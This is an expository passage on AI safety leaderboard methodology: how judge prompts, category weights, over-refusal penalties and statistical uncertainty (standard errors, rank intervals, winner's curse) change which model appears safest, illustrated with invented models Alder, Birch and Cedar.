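Every unit so far depends on someone deciding which answers count as failures. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) tested how much this decision depends on the instructions given to the judge model. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same answers under 12 sets of instructions.

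All 12 prompts used the same definition of harm. They differed in whether they called for assessing an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending only on the instructions, while GPT-4.1's varied by 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from the wording rather than the deliberate differences in approach. Changing the wording alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points.

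The order of the models was steadier than their scores. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every possible pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. Six models make 15 pairs, so two rankings that differ on one pair have a tau of (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87. The average tau between the 12 rankings was 0.89, so the rankings from two sets of instructions typically differed on at most one pair. DeepSeek V3 came last every time, and MiniMax M2 was always first or tied for first.

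The disagreements were in the middle of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower failure rate than GLM-5 under nine sets of instructions, a higher one under two and the same rate under one. When Zhang divided the work among three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, which is equivalent to about two swapped pairs. Readers can therefore put some trust in a wide gap between the top and bottom of a table, but should be cautious about preferring the third-placed model to the fourth.

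Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where failure rates varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Judges may reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrased lyric breaks copyright. A leaderboard limited to weapons would be more stable in absolute terms, but the failure rate for chemical and biological requests still varied by 4.3 points, which is large relative to its average of 5.5%.

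Grading models relative to a reference does not remove the problem. If GPT-4.1 were the reference under MLCommons' scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get a Good with one of Zhang's sets of instructions (5.8% against GPT-4.1's 3.9%) and a Poor with another (21.8% against GPT-4.1's 5.2%). Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so nobody knows which instructions produced the most accurate verdicts.

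Using the same judge for every model seems fair, but it isn't enough if the judge makes more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a formula:

reported rate = (failures caught × true rate) + (safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models both truly fail half the time. If the judge catches 76% of one model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers as failures, it will report a failure rate of 46%. If it catches 90% of the other model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, it will report 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so publishing its overall accuracy would not reveal the bias.

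Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of answering safely for a failure, but rarely made this error with other models. AI judges may also favour their own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That result is about preference, not safety, but it is a reason for caution when a judge is also one of the models being ranked, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in Zhang's experiment.

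FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human verdicts on 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of acceptable answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. It missed a similar share from Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which supports Timm and colleagues' claim that its errors don't affect the comparison. The evidence is weaker for the strongest developers, because none of the sample's 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 counted as a jailbreak after a second review. The check therefore could not measure how often the judge would miss a jailbreak from those models.

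The 75% threshold for universal jailbreaks makes the judge's misses matter more. In biology, the judge missed a third of jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. The miss rate comes from only 60 answers, and it can't be the same for every attack, because Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it seems.

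Counting a request as failed if any of several attempts is flagged can instead overstate a model's failure rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, a model that always answers safely will appear to fail on about 11% of requests over five attempts.

Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different judges. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM Safety sends the requests unmodified and uses its own judge, while the original HarmBench applies 16 kinds of attack to them and uses a different judge. A developer's reported "HarmBench score" could come from either version.

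### Which number suits which reader

For a company building an ordinary product, the most useful number is usually the failure rate on one attempt. Most of its customers aren't trying to make the model fail, and the company can estimate its total failures by multiplying the rate by the number of risky requests it expects. This rate also takes the least work to measure and is the easiest for others to check.

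A security team should look at repeated attempts. If it blocks an account after five refusals, Arena's five-try figure is close to what it needs. No one can block a person who has downloaded an open-weight model, so for those models an operator should report the rate after 1, 5, 20 and perhaps 100 tries. If the curve keeps rising, the model is like Elm. If it flattens, the model is like Dogwood and will keep refusing some requests however often they are repeated.

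Officials worried about weapons have the best reason to use cost. Someone planning an attack needs reliable answers to many questions, so an occasional lapse may not help them much. Officials can also use cost to compare safeguards with other obstacles, such as the price of equipment. But a legal minimum in dollars would require testers to use the same tools and do the same amount of searching each time. Otherwise, the same model could pass one year and fail the next because the testers had improved.

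Grades suit readers who have only a minute and want to avoid a bad choice, including many journalists and small buyers. They don't help much in choosing between two decent models, so a buyer who needs to do that should read the detailed report behind the grade.

Operators can serve several of these readers by publishing the result of every run, along with the judge's instructions. Anyone could then calculate a one-try or five-try rate, or try a different judge on the same answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a bad comparison often cannot be corrected later without such detailed records. For dangerous requests, the operator may have to withhold the text of the answers, but it can still list which numbered requests failed on which tries without revealing anything dangerous.

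## Combining categories into one score

The simplest formula for an aggregate score is a weighted mean:

aggregate score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a model's result in one category, each w is that category's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The choice of weights can decide which model wins. The three invented models show this (leaving aside whether chance could explain such small gaps):

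| Rule | Weights (severe misuse / fraud / harassment) | Alder | Birch | Cedar | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 1,000 prompts | 10 / 40 / 50 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 4.4% | Alder |
| Count categories equally | 33 / 33 / 33 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 4.0% | Cedar |
| Favour severe misuse | 70 / 20 / 10 | 5.4% | 2.6% | 3.4% | Birch |

An operator could defend any of these rules. Pooling counts every failure equally, which makes sense if the prompts mirror what people ask. But each category's weight depends on how many prompts it has, so harassment may make up half the score only because harassment prompts are easy to write.

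Equal weights avoid that problem but depend on how the operator draws the categories. If the operator splits severe misuse into chemical and biological misuse, and each model's failure rate is the same in both, severe misuse makes up half the score and Birch ties with Cedar at 3.75%. The third rule reflects the view that helping with a weapon is worse than writing an insult. Most people would agree, but it is hard to justify giving severe misuse a weight of 70% rather than 45%. At 45%, Cedar would rank first if the other two categories shared the rest equally.

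Operators can show readers how much the ranking depends on the weights. If fraud and harassment equally split the weight not given to severe misuse, Alder ranks first when severe misuse has a weight below 25%, Cedar between 25% and 50%, and Birch above 50%. Readers who know roughly how much they care about severe misuse can then see which model ranks first by their priorities. If one model had the lowest failure rate in every category, it would rank first under any weights, and the operator could say that instead.

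Categories with equal weights can still affect the ranking unequally. A category in which nearly every model does well raises all their scores but does little to separate them. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Their overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, and a reader who saw only those scores could not tell that the average for privacy and impersonation was so low.

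Replacing some of the tests also changes the weights. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the tests in its Intelligence Index, which measures ability rather than safety. The new version gives a quarter of the weight to each of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and the company publishes the weight of every test. After the change, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tests can spread scores out, which may explain part of the increase. Either way, a developer could have fallen further behind without changing its model.

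### Limiting how far one category can offset another

A weighted mean lets a good result in one category offset a bad one in another at a fixed rate. With weights of 70/20/10, one extra percentage point of failure on severe misuse affects the score as much as seven extra points on harassment. Pooling these prompts instead makes one point on harassment count as much as five points on severe misuse, a weighting few operators would choose deliberately.

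Ranking models by their worst category rules out such trades. Cedar comes first with a worst failure rate of 5%, followed by Alder with 6% and Birch with 7%. This suits a buyer who expects attackers to look for the weakest point. But the method gives a model no credit for improving in any other category, and it treats Birch's 7% on harassment as worse than Alder's 6% on severe misuse. An operator who thinks severe misuse is worse would have to adjust the rates first, which means choosing weights again.

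A geometric mean multiplies the n category results together and takes the nth root. For Alder's failure rates, this gives the cube root of 6 × 5 × 2, or 3.9%. Cedar gets the same score, because 3 × 4 × 5 is also 60, and Birch ranks first with 3.5%. An operator who uses this method assumes that equal proportional changes matter equally, so cutting a failure rate from 2% to 1% counts as much as cutting one from 40% to 20%. A model with no failures in one category gets a perfect score of zero, however badly it does in the others.

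Taking the geometric mean of safe-answer rates instead of failure rates puts Cedar first with 96.0%, ahead of Alder with 95.7% and Birch with 95.3%. It also gives a score of zero to any model that always fails in one category. An operator who says only that the score is a geometric mean therefore hasn't told readers which rates it uses, and that choice can change the ranking.

HiveTrace's leaderboard for telling harmful content from safe content combines results using harmonic means. A harmonic mean divides the number of results by the sum of their reciprocals, which pulls the score towards the weakest result. Results of 90, 90 and 30 have a harmonic mean of 54 and an ordinary mean of 70. HiveTrace says this method prevents high results on easy datasets from masking a poor one, but it only reduces the masking, since 54 is still well above 30.

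### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to bypass safeguards.

Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same types of harm. The company combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, using a "refusal-weighted mean" that gives refusals more weight. It includes the harmless requests to penalise over-refusal.

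The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Starting with these severe harms makes it easier to justify favouring refusals. The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. These categories therefore have a weight of zero in the score, though the company plans to add them later.

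The choice of harms still affects what the index can show. Most of the tests involve a user who wants something harmful. The index omits several harms that a model does to its user, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (designs that trick people). Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Two of those partners, NVIDIA and Microsoft, helped develop the index's list of risks and also make AI models. Developers have less reason than customers to prioritise dark patterns, though this doesn't show that the two companies influenced the choice in their own favour.

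### Testing with and without filters

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out.

Testing an open-weight model without an outside filter is a fair way to measure that danger, and it also matches some legitimate uses. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), by the data company Scale AI, gives the example of a defence analyst who uses an open-weight model on a closed network with no outside filter. But a company that runs the same model behind a good filter has more protection than the score suggests. A low score for an open-weight model may therefore reflect poor safety training, the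 missing filter or both.

Ubicloud, a cloud company with its own safety score, excludes prompts that a provider's filter blocks before they reach the model, and reports them separately. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 20 of the other 40. A test of the whole service would give it 80%, while Ubicloud's method would give the model 50%. The 80% figure is more useful to a customer of that service, and the 50% figure is more useful for comparing the models themselves.

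At launch, the index's main chart showed 26 of 56 models. A model ranked tenth on a chart like that could be as low as fortieth overall if all 30 hidden models scored higher.

### How much more should refusals count?

"Refusal-weighted" describes any weight above 50% on harmful requests, and the exact figure can decide the winner. Results from the original version of FORTRESS, a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, show how. *FORTRESS* (2025) reports an average risk score for answers to dangerous prompts and an over-refusal score for harmless ones, both from 0 to 100, with lower numbers better. The last two columns combine them with two possible weightings, the first number being the weight on risk:

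| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Combined 60/40 | Combined 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 40.3 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 | 46.9 | 58.6 |

OpenAI's o1 ranks first when risk gets 60% of the weight, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first when it gets 75%. They change places at about 69%. The table doesn't show who leads the Safety Index, because these are older models and that index counts refusals rather than scoring risk.

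The harmless prompts also affect the ranking less than one might expect. A model that refused everything would have a risk score of 0 and an over-refusal score of 100, for a combined score of 40 with a 60/40 weighting or 25 with a 75/25 weighting. It would rank third either way, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A harmonic mean of the two success rates would give it a score of zero and put it last.

One way to choose the weights is to consider how common each type of request is and how much damage each mistake does:

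weight on harmful requests / weight on harmless requests = (frequency of harmful requests × cost of answering one) / (frequency of harmless requests × cost of refusing one)

With a 75/25 weighting, the left side equals 3. If harmless requests of this type are ten times as common as harmful ones, the operator is treating one harmful answer as 30 times as bad as one needless refusal. A ratio of 30 seems far too low for instructions that would help someone make a nerve agent, and may be too high for an insulting joke. No single weight suits every harm, so Artificial Analysis has good reason to keep the first version narrow.

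Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard keeps the risk and over-refusal scores separate. It ranks models by risk and shows the over-refusal score in parentheses, so over-refusal has no effect on rank.

The weights also affect developers' incentives. Scale AI gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning extra safety training, a service it has an interest in promoting. The first stage cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages cut it to 15.3 but raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 12.5%. Those later stages improve the model's result by 5.5 points on a leaderboard that ranks by risk alone, by 3 points if risk counts for 75% and over-refusal for 25%, and by only half a point if the two count equally, which might not be worth the annoyance to users.

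### Why diverse tests make unstable rankings

Operators might hope to avoid choosing weights by combining ranks instead of scores. Each category would rank the models, and the model with the best average rank would win. A theorem about elections, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, explains why this doesn't solve the problem. With three or more candidates, no method of turning voters' rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

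- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two, not on who else is running.
- No single voter always determines the result.

In their 2024 paper *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied the theorem to AI by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate.

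Average ranks fail the second condition. Cedar ranks second on severe misuse, first on fraud and second on harassment, for an average of 1.67. Alder ranks third, second and first, for an average of 2. Suppose two new models, Fir and Ginkgo, come last on severe misuse and fraud but land between Alder and Cedar on harassment. Cedar drops to fourth on harassment and its average becomes 2.33, so Alder takes the lead, even though neither Alder nor Cedar has changed and the new models rank below both overall.

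A weighted mean of failure rates doesn't have this flaw, because a new entrant doesn't change the other models' scores. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, whereas a mean also uses how far apart the models are. But the operator has to decide how much a percentage point in one category counts relative to a point in another. Some operators rescale each category so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0. This brings the problem back, because a new entrant that does far worse than the others in one category would squeeze their scores together there, and that category would then have less influence on their overall order.

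Zhang and Hardt also measured the stability of seven existing benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the tests within a benchmark differed in how they ranked models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered. The weights hardly matter when all the tests rank models the same way, but then one test would have been enough. Tests that rank models differently each add information, but they also make the overall order depend heavily on how the operator combines them.

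Safety tests may be especially prone to this. The four models in the FORTRESS table rank in exactly opposite orders on risk and over-refusal, so their overall order depends entirely on how the two scores are weighted. But these models were chosen for the paper's summary to illustrate the trade-off, and a full list would probably show less extreme disagreement.

### When users disagree

Rankings based on votes have a similar problem when voters disagree. Arena's rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats all the votes as if one average person had cast them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, shows what this can hide, using two invented populations that choose among six models, a to f.

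Two populations of users can have different tastes and still produce the same ranking. In the first population, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second consists of ten equal groups with more varied tastes, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking, with a first and f last. If people try only the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the first see only the three models they like least.

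Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The limit for a top three is one third, so the list of a, b and c fails in the first population, where 40% of users prefer f to all three. Moving f up to third place fixes this and keeps the majority's two favourites at the top.

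They also designed a method for producing such rankings from votes. It chooses models in rounds, each time looking for ones that suit users whom earlier choices served badly. They proved only a fairly weak guarantee for it. For a single list, the limit is about 16/k instead of 1/k, which is 100% or more for any list of up to 16 models and so guarantees nothing about a top ten. The method did much better than that in experiments based on Arena's data, where the usual Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes violated local stability. But it needs more comparisons from each user as the list grows, and many people may not stay to make them.

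Representing users fairly is a good aim for a ranking of preferences, but a doubtful one for safety. It would help a large minority of users equally whether they wanted a more cautious model or one that assists with fraud. The victims of the fraud might not be users, so they would have no vote.

### Letting readers choose the weights

Leaderboards can also respond to disagreement by letting readers set the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, tried this with 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, collected from April to July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics, then grouped those into 53 broader topics and eight main areas. AI models did much of the sorting, and the researchers corrected it by hand.

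About 30% of the Arena prompts concerned programming and software development. Because Arena pools votes across topics, programming has roughly that much influence on the overall ranking, although nobody chose that weight. Model rankings varied between topics, so the overall ranking may be a poor guide for someone who never writes code.

Some votes gave the team little information about the models. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", and users picked a winner for 79% of them even though the answers often barely differed. In another 205, users asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Together these prompts are only about 1% of the data, so the large share of programming prompts is the more serious problem.

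The team then built an interface that shows which topics the votes cover. Users select groups of prompts, decide how much each should count and see how the ranking changes. Ten practitioners tried using it to choose a model. The results suggest it helped them look beyond the overall ranking and think about their own needs, but a qualitative study of ten people can't show whether they would choose better models.

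A safety leaderboard could use the same design, letting users set a weight for each type of harm and for over-refusal. A school could give self-harm a high weight, and a security company could insist on answers to harmless questions about hacking. But a buyer's bad choice can also harm other people. A shop that wants a customer-service chatbot loses sales when the bot refuses ordinary questions or insults someone, but loses almost nothing if the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. The weights that suit the shop could therefore favor a model that endangers other people.

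Adjustable weights also make it easier for developers to advertise selectively. The developers of Alder, Birch and Cedar could each publish a screenshot of a weighting that ranks their own model first. An operator can make this harder by publishing default weights before running the tests and labelling any other ranking as customised.

### The case for a single score

One argument for single scores is that they attract attention, since a journalist with one paragraph can report which model came first but not 17 separate results. However, Whitehead wrote a headline about the gaps between models without naming a winner. Gray Swan also gives journalists individual test results to report. Its page for Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with failure rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks. One headline is weak evidence about the press. A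 better test would be to give journalists the same results with and without an overall score and compare what they write.

Supporters of an overall score argue that it makes developers more accountable by stopping them from advertising their best category and ignoring the rest. Public information is lacking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that almost all leading developers report results on tests of ability, but that responsible-AI benchmarking isn't keeping up with the technology. Kaiyom and colleagues add that even when outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research test models before release, other researchers can't corroborate the results.

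A table with one column per category addresses these complaints by publishing every model's results on the same tests. An overall score can even weaken accountability. If Alder's developer fixed six harassment failures while severe-misuse failures doubled from 6 to 12, the pooled failure rate would stay at 3.6%, and anyone who followed only that number would miss both changes.

The best argument for a single score is that many decisions need one answer. A company that will buy only one model has to weigh over-refusal against risk. If the leaderboard's operator doesn't choose the weights, a purchasing manager will, perhaps hastily and without explaining them. An operator who has thought about the weights and published them may well do better. This supports offering a default score, but companies with different needs can still reasonably choose different models.

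Officials often need to decide whether a model is acceptable rather than which one is best. They can do this by setting a limit in each category, so that a model's politeness cannot offset its failures on weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* takes a similar approach to safeguards. Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard made up of defences that some developers already use. Among the invented models, a maximum failure rate of 5% in every category would admit only Cedar. A limit of 3% for severe misuse and 7% for the other two categories would also admit Birch. Officials would still have to justify the limits they chose.

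## Estimating and stating the uncertainty

Across all 1,000 prompts, the invented models fail on 36 (Alder, 3.6%), 44 (Cedar, 4.4%) and 60 (Birch, 6.0%). Another 1,000 prompts of the same kinds would have given slightly different counts, and Cedar might have failed less often than Alder. A few standard formulas estimate this variation from just the failure rate and the number of prompts, so readers can often apply them to a table that shows no uncertainty.

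### From a failure count to an interval

The usual approach treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set of similar prompts. A model's true failure rate is the rate it would have on the whole set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for tests of language models, borrowing from methods that other sciences have used for decades. The first step is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

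standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. For Alder this is √(0.036 × 0.964 / 1,000), or 0.59 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate:

| Invented model | Failure rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.6% | 0.59 points | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Cedar | 4.4% | 0.65 points | 3.1% to 5.7% |
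| Birch | 6.0% | 0.75 points | 4.5% to 7.5% |

If the operator repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the width takes four times as many prompts.

The formula is unreliable when there are very few failures. Birch failed on 1 of the 100 severe-misuse prompts, for which the formula gives an interval from −1% to 3%, but a failure rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives about 0.03% to 5.4%, so Birch's true rate could be close to zero or five times the published figure.

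Even the large gap between Alder's six failures and Birch's one on the same prompts could be luck. If two equally safe models had seven failures between them, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen about 12% of the time.

A perfect score is also uncertain. A model with a true failure rate of 3% passes 100 prompts in a row about one time in 20. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, the threshold for MLCommons' top grade, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

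This matters to an official who sets a limit of, say, 5% for severe misuse. Cedar failed on 3 of the 100 prompts, so its observed rate is under the limit, but its true rate could be as high as 8.5%. If the official wants the whole interval to be under 5%, only a model with no failures can pass a 100-prompt test.

### Comparing two models

The intervals for Alder and Birch overlap between 4.5% and 4.8%. It is tempting to conclude that the two models may be equally safe, but for both true rates to lie in that overlap, Alder would have to have been lucky and Birch unlucky on the same test. That is less likely than either one alone. The right method is to calculate an interval for the difference:

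standard error of a difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors. The intervals in the last column below are wider to allow for three comparisons at once, which matters for ranks.

| Pair | Gap in failure rate | 95% interval | Corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar minus Alder | 0.8 points | −0.9 to 2.5 | −1.3 to 2.9 |
| Birch minus Cedar | 1.6 points | −0.3 to 3.5 | −0.8 to 4.0 |
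| Birch minus Alder | 2.4 points | 0.5 to 4.3 | 0.1 to 4.7 |

Only the interval in the last row excludes zero. Alder is very probably safer than Birch on prompts like these, but whether Cedar is safer than either of them is unsettled.

The order of the two models is unsettled, but with no other information about them, there is roughly an 82% chance that Alder's true rate is lower than Cedar's. A buyer who has to pick one of them at the same price should pick Alder. The uncertainty matters more to a company that would have to pay to switch from Cedar, or to a journalist about to write that Alder is the safer model.

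Miller also gives a formula for calculating how many prompts a test needs. An operator would need about 9,400 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.8 points between models like Alder and Cedar, whereas HarmBench has 321. This calculation ignores that both models answered the same prompts.

Weights change the uncertainty as well as the score. The standard error of a weighted score is:

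√(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₙ²SEₙ²)

With weights of 70/20/10 in favour of severe misuse, Birch ranked first, 2.8 points ahead of Alder. That lead is larger than Alder's lead over Birch when the prompts are pooled, but its interval runs from about −0.8 to 6.4 because 70% of the score depends on only 100 prompts. An operator who gives a category a high weight should write more prompts for it.

### Shared prompts and related prompts

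The formula for a difference assumes that luck affects the two models separately. On most leaderboards every model gets the same prompts, so if the sample happens to include many hard ones, all the models suffer. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes this shared luck. Miller's formula for the paired comparison is:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

The correlation r is high when both models fail on the same prompts. Suppose Alder and Cedar both fail on 20 prompts, Alder alone fails on 16 more, and Cedar alone fails on 24 more. The interval for their difference then narrows from −0.9 to 2.5 to about −0.4 to 2.0. Given their failures in each category, they can share at most 29, and even then the interval would be −0.1 to 1.7. Pairing can't establish which of these two models ranks higher, but it needs no extra testing and would establish the order of many other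 pairs. Outsiders can do it only if the operator publishes results for each prompt.

Related prompts make a score less certain than the same number of unrelated ones would. Many safety tests reword one request in several ways or combine it with a series of jailbreaks, as the original HarmBench does. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten separate requests. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results are within each group of related prompts. On real results from Anthropic models, clustering made the standard error about three times as large for DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.9 times as large for MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages.

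For groups of equal size m, whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the invented operator had written 100 requests and reworded each one ten ways, a correlation of 0.08 would be enough for the interval for Alder and Birch to include zero. With a correlation of 1, the test would be only as precise as one with 100 prompts, and the interval would run from −3.5 to 8.3.

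Repeated runs of the same request are also correlated. In Arena's agent safety ranking, treating all 3,675 runs as independent gives MiniMax M3.1 Flash's compliance rate a standard error of 0.8 points. Grouping the five runs of each request raises the standard error to at least 1.1 points.

Repeating questions still helps, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. But repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test.

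Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how these corrections can change a conclusion. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests, so it looks like the better model. After pairing and clustering, Galleon's lead on the third test is the only one that chance can't easily explain.

### From intervals to ranks

A leaderboard compares many models at once, which makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally safe, about nine or ten pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level.

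Holm's procedure, a common correction for multiple comparisons, starts from the p-value of each comparison, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal. For the invented models, the p-values are 0.012 for Alder and Birch, 0.11 for Cedar and Birch, and 0.36 for Alder and Cedar. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, and 0.012 is. The next has to be below 0.05 / 2, or 0.025. Since 0.11 is above that, the procedure stops there and establishes only the difference between Alder and Birch.

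A model's rank interval is the range of ranks consistent with the data. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse.

| Invented model | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | None | Birch | 1–2 |
| Cedar | None | None | 1–3 |
| Birch | Alder | None | 2–3 |

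Even this limited conclusion depends on two prompts. If Birch had failed 58 times instead of 60, the test would not have established any differences, and all three rank intervals would be 1–3.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build intervals in nearly this way, applying Holm's correction to one model's comparisons at a time. In simulations with known true ranks, where some models were exactly tied, their intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap, which re-ranks the models on many random resamples of the results, produced intervals that contained it only 66% of the time. This is a serious failure for a popular shortcut, because readers need to be warned when models are nearly tied.

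Neuhof and Benjamini then added a second level, because a leaderboard usually covers several tasks and a buyer may care about one that isn't on it. For each model, they take the rank intervals from all the tasks, discard the most extreme bounds and use the rest to predict the model's rank on a new task.

One of their two benchmarks was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with results for 15 language models. In high-school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the intervals overlapped almost completely, so the data could not separate any of the models. An average over all 57 subjects would hide this difference. The team also held out ten subjects to check the predictions, which covered the new ranks at the intended rate, but that rate was only 45%, a much weaker guarantee than the usual 95%.

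Their other benchmark, TabArena, compares 44 non-language models that make predictions from tables of data. Its overall score placed one version of a simple method, KNN, above five other models, but the rank intervals showed every version of KNN consistently near the bottom across datasets. A buyer with a new dataset should therefore expect KNN to do badly. Two of the best models, RealMLP and CatBoost, had identical overall intervals for different reasons. RealMLP's rank was well established on some datasets and uncertain on others, while CatBoost's was uncertain on most.

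This second level would be harder to use for safety. It assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones, and a new kind of harm may not resemble earlier ones. It also needs many tasks. With six categories of harm, it could guarantee at most about 66% coverage, and only by using nearly the full spread of each model's ranks.

Rank intervals can show a clear leader. Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to 45 models in an older set of votes from Arena, which publishes its own rank ranges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, and the next six models all had intervals that started at 2 and ended at 7 or 8.

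### How often the winner is really the best

Most headlines are about the model in first place, but an interval for that model's score doesn't show how likely it is to be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests this by resampling prompts in data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks open-weight models by ability. The reported winner was actually the best model only 0–58% of the time, depending on the data.

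The paper's remedy is a method called Multiple Comparisons with the Best. It resamples the prompts many times, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together, and checks how far each model falls short of its best rival. Any model whose shortfall could be due to chance stays on a list of possible winners. The researchers set the cutoff so that the list includes the true best model at least 95% of the time. On the calibrated data, the lists contained 8 to 35 models. In the invented example, the list would contain Alder and Cedar.

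The paper's title calls top rankings "coin flips", which fairly describes who comes first but overstates the problem for a buyer. When dozens of models are nearly tied, the leader will rarely be the best, but a buyer who chooses it will still get a model almost as good as the best. The people most likely to go wrong are those who treat first place as an achievement in itself, such as a developer that advertises it or a journalist who reports that the lead has changed hands.

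The winner's score is also likely to be too good, because the model in first place has often had some luck. Suppose ten models all have a true failure rate of 4%, and each answers 1,000 prompts. If their luck is independent, the lowest measured failure rate will average about 3.0%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 benchmarks of ability and answer quality.

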